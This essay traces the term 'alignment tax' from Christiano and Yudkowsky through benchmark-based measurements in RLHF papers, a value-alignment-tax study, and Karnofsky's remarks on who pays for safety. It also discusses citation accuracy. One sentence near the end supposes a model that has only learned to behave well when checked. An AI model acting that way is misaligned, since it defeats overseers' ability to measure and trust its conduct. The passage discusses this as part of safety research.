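A paper can cite just one part of a map, as long as it doesn't imply that the part is the whole. For example, a paper on training methods can cite Christiano for the difference between outer and inner alignment without discussing war or unemployment. It would be wrong to say that Christiano divides the task of making AI go well into outer and inner alignment, because those are branches several levels down his tree. It would also mislead readers to cite him accurately and then conclude that AI will go well once researchers have solved both.

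By this standard, the redrawn tree is clearly a fair narrowing, because it states what it leaves out and why. DeepMind's safety paper does the same for mistakes and structural risks, which it leaves outside its plan. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry is fair for a simpler reason: an encyclopedia entry on one idea is only meant to cover that idea. Single terms can be used even further from their original context. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, applies "alignment tax" to the way safety testing slows a developer down. Dasdan's sentence is the hardest of the six to judge. A reader who knew nothing else about Dafoe would probably think the agenda is only about international coordination, though the sentence doesn't say so.

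Medical researchers have measured a related problem on a much larger scale. There, a quotation error is a statement that the cited source doesn't support, whether or not the author used quotation marks. In *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (2015), Jergas and Baethge combined 28 studies and estimated that about 25% of quotations contained an error, with major errors in about 12%. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025), the same two researchers combined 46 studies covering some 32,000 quotations and estimated a total of about 17%, with major errors in 8%. The later review found no significant improvement over time, so the lower figures don't show that authors had become more careful.

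If authors who cite the three maps made errors at the later rate, a sample of six would contain about one error. But the medical studies checked whether a source supports a particular statement, while the table classifies citations by how much of the source they pass on, so a citation can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Leech and colleagues kept all four of Dafoe's risks, but a strict checker might object to their wording about nuclear war. The same checker would accept Dasdan's sentence, because Dafoe does call for international coordination.

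## What happened to the idea of an alignment tax?

Christiano's alignment tax is everything developers give up by insisting on an aligned system. People can either reduce this tax or get developers to accept it. In most machine-learning papers since 2021, the term means only the performance a model loses on standard tests when its developer trains it to behave better.

### A rival that skips the cost

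Suppose two companies sell the same AI service. An unaligned system costs $100 per customer to build and run, and an aligned one costs $120. Customers will pay only $5 more for the aligned system because they can't see most of the benefit. A company that aligns its system therefore spends an extra $20 per customer to earn an extra $5, and a rival that doesn't can undercut it.

The rival might decide differently if research made alignment cheaper, or if a government fined companies $25 for each customer they serve with an unaligned system.

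| Situation | Cost of aligning, per customer | Cost of not aligning, per customer | What the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | $20 | $5 in lost revenue | Skips alignment |
| Research cuts the tax to 2% | $2 | $5 | Aligns |
| Fine, and inspectors always catch the rival | $20 | $30 | Aligns |
| Fine, and inspectors catch it half the time | $20 | $17.50 on average | Skips alignment |
| Research halves the tax, and inspectors catch it half the time | $10 | $17.50 on average | Aligns |

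With a $20 tax, inspectors have to catch the rival more than 60% of the time. If research halves the tax, a catch rate above 20% is enough, so technical progress makes a rule easier to enforce.

The responses also differ in who pays. Research funders pay once. Under the fine, both companies spend an extra $20 per customer and probably pass much of it on in higher prices. A voluntary agreement would have a similar effect if each company could check that the other was complying. But neither a fine nor an agreement would apply to a rival in a country that hasn't adopted it.

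### Yudkowsky's idea and Christiano's talk

The earliest use Wiktionary lists for *alignment tax* is from Christiano's talk on 29 August 2019. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He may also have heard the phrase from someone else, since he introduced it by saying that he liked "this notion".

In a 2017 page recommended by the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*, Yudkowsky estimated how much longer it would take to build AI carefully. He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every corner, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to have a better than 25% chance of building an aligned system. He thought the careful project would normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever was less. He pointed out that NASA had written almost bug-free software for some projects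 at 100 times the cost per line, and that most of the cost of a rocket goes on keeping it from exploding. These examples make a large tax plausible, but they can't show how large it will be for AI.

In his talk, Christiano described a tension between having an AI system that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent or intelligent. So lost performance was part of the idea from the start. LessWrong's entry *alignment tax* keeps the wider meaning, which also includes developers' time and computing power. The tax is highest when aligning a system makes it useless. Wiktionary, however, now defines the tax only as a reduction in an AI system's capabilities.

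### From costs to test scores

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found a way to measure the alignment tax. They called an assistant aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. They began with a very simple method: placing 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, before each request. They then tested the same models with and without this prompt.

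On two coding tests, the prompt made small models noticeably worse but improved the two largest, which had 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Askell and colleagues therefore wrote of alignment "bonuses" as well as taxes. On Lambada, a test of predicting words in a passage, the prompt imposed a small tax on models of every size, though changes in formatting affected the scores much more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger methods of alignment might still impose a substantial tax.

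Ouyang and colleagues applied the term "alignment tax" to a stronger method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. When they trained the model using reinforcement learning from human feedback, its performance fell on several public language tests. In a line that Wiktionary quotes, they say that a tax "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable". A rival that skips alignment could therefore gain an advantage.

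Both groups could have learned about the tax from Christiano himself. Askell and colleagues cite six papers that he co-wrote, though not his 2019 talk, and thank him for helpful discussions. He and Askell both co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The narrower meaning therefore developed among people well placed to know the wider one, and it doesn't appear to have come from misunderstanding his talk.

Later authors usually cite these two papers instead of Christiano, sometimes inaccurately. *CheXalign* (2024), a paper on models that interpret chest X-rays, cites both as observing that reinforcement learning from human feedback can reduce performance. But Askell and colleagues measured the tax only for their prompt and for a way of training a model to behave as if it had read the prompt.

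### Small taxes, large taxes and different baselines

Researchers usually measure the tax by testing a model before and after alignment training and counting any drop in its scores. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the tax grew as training made a model better at earning the reward for pleasing people. Simply averaging the model's parameters from before and after training gave the best compromise between reward and test scores. Averaging only the lower layers improved both. This is tax reduction in Christiano's sense, because developers can use the method without having to be persuaded to accept a worse product.

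Estimates of the tax vary widely. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports that performance on SuperNI, a collection of language tasks, fell by about 12.3 percentage points with one reward design. In *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), one model's results on six sets of questions fell by less than 1%, and another model improved on some of them.

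These figures depend heavily on which baseline researchers use. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) compared its trained models with the original model, before any alignment training. It found that training on examples of good answers lowered average scores, while its own method raised them moderately. CheXalign used a baseline that had already been trained on examples, and found that further training left average performance about the same.

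*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, starts from a model that already has a prompt for conversation. It found a negligible tax on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But the size of the tax depends on the baseline. If a model scores 70 on its own and 66 with a prompt, and further training leaves it at 66, the tax is four points relative to the original model and zero relative to the prompted one.

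The choice of test matters too. The Sparrow paper and *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* both include TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers, when they measure the alignment tax. Askell and colleagues used the same test to measure honesty, which they counted as part of alignment. A higher score may therefore show that the training worked, but it is weak evidence about whether the model lost other abilities.

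Despite these problems, the narrower meaning made it possible to test for an alignment tax, and several of these papers found little or none. Yudkowsky's claim would be much harder to test, since nobody is likely to build the same advanced system twice, once carefully and once carelessly.

Test scores don't measure the money and time that developers spend on alignment, or whether anyone will accept the loss in performance. A company might accept a model that scores two points lower if customers find it much more pleasant to use, but reject one that loses no points if the training costs too much. The scores also measure only the performance lost to a particular technique, which may not be enough to align a more capable system. If a model has merely learned to behave well when someone is checking, a measured tax of 1% doesn't show how much performance developers would have to give up to get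 a model that people can trust.

### A tax on other values

*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) extends the term from lost performance to changes in a model's values, citing a later version of *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* as the term's source. For example, Chen and Shen measure whether trying to make a model care more about security also changes its other values, such as its support for tradition or independence.

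Chen and Shen built a set of 29,568 examples, each pairing an everyday situation with an action that supports or violates a value. A model rates the actions on a five-point scale before and after the developer tries to change one value. They group the answers into ten broad values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory and calculate how strongly the changes in each pair of values rise and fall together across situations. The more closely the changes move together, the higher the tax.

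Two models can make similar progress on the intended value but have different alignment taxes. When Chen and Shen used two examples to make models favour security, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved by 0.08 with a tax of 0.11, while GPT-4o-mini improved by 0.07 with a tax of 0.15. Across all their experiments with prompts, the tax varied little, from 0.09 to 0.15, although the change in the intended value ranged from −0.18 to 0.83.

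Chen and Shen count linked changes as a tax even when they are welcome. If training a model to be more honest also made it kinder in the same situations, the tax would go up. They reason that a developer who can't change one value without changing others has less control over the result. This is a useful warning for developers, but it is far from Christiano's question. The company with the $120 system might not notice that its model's values were closely linked, or lose any customers because of it.

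### Who pays at an AI company?

In July 2025, Karnofsky discussed the "safety tax" with Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Wiblin asked how Anthropic could keep up with its competitors while many of its staff worked on precautions that those competitors might skip. Karnofsky called this a completely legitimate concern and said he still had it, but that things had gone better than he expected.

His first explanation was that many of Anthropic's best people joined because they wanted to work for a company that pays the safety tax, and their ability helps it afford the tax. He thought the same was true of good managers, some of whom wouldn't want to run a company whose approach to safety troubled them. In the example with two companies, better staff would have to save the careful company $15 per customer for it to match its rival's profits. That is possible, but not every company could pay the tax this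 way, because if all of them were equally careful, none could use its caution to attract better staff than the rest.

Karnofsky also wanted to make the tax very small, and compared this to solar power. Governments subsidised research for years, and eventually solar panels could compete with coal on their own merits. He suggested reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example from AI, for people who think it is good. Another example was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which make it harder for users to trick a model into breaking its rules. Making them effective took a lot of work, and making them cheap enough for other companies to adopt easily took even more.

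This approach combines Christiano's two responses, since somebody pays a large cost up front so that everyone faces a smaller one later. It doesn't settle who pays first. A company that funds the research and shares the results also helps rivals that contributed nothing, which is one reason governments subsidised solar power.

Wiblin suggested that competition might become so fierce that Anthropic would have to put almost all its resources into keeping up. Karnofsky called that "a very strong possibility". He added that other people feared the opposite, that one company's advantage would compound until it was far ahead of everyone else. Such a company could accept a large safety tax without losing its lead, but nobody could force it to do so.

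Karnofsky did not expect cheap methods and talented staff to be enough without government policy. In the example, that policy would be a rule that covers both companies, with inspectors who catch the rival breaking it often enough to make alignment the cheaper choice.
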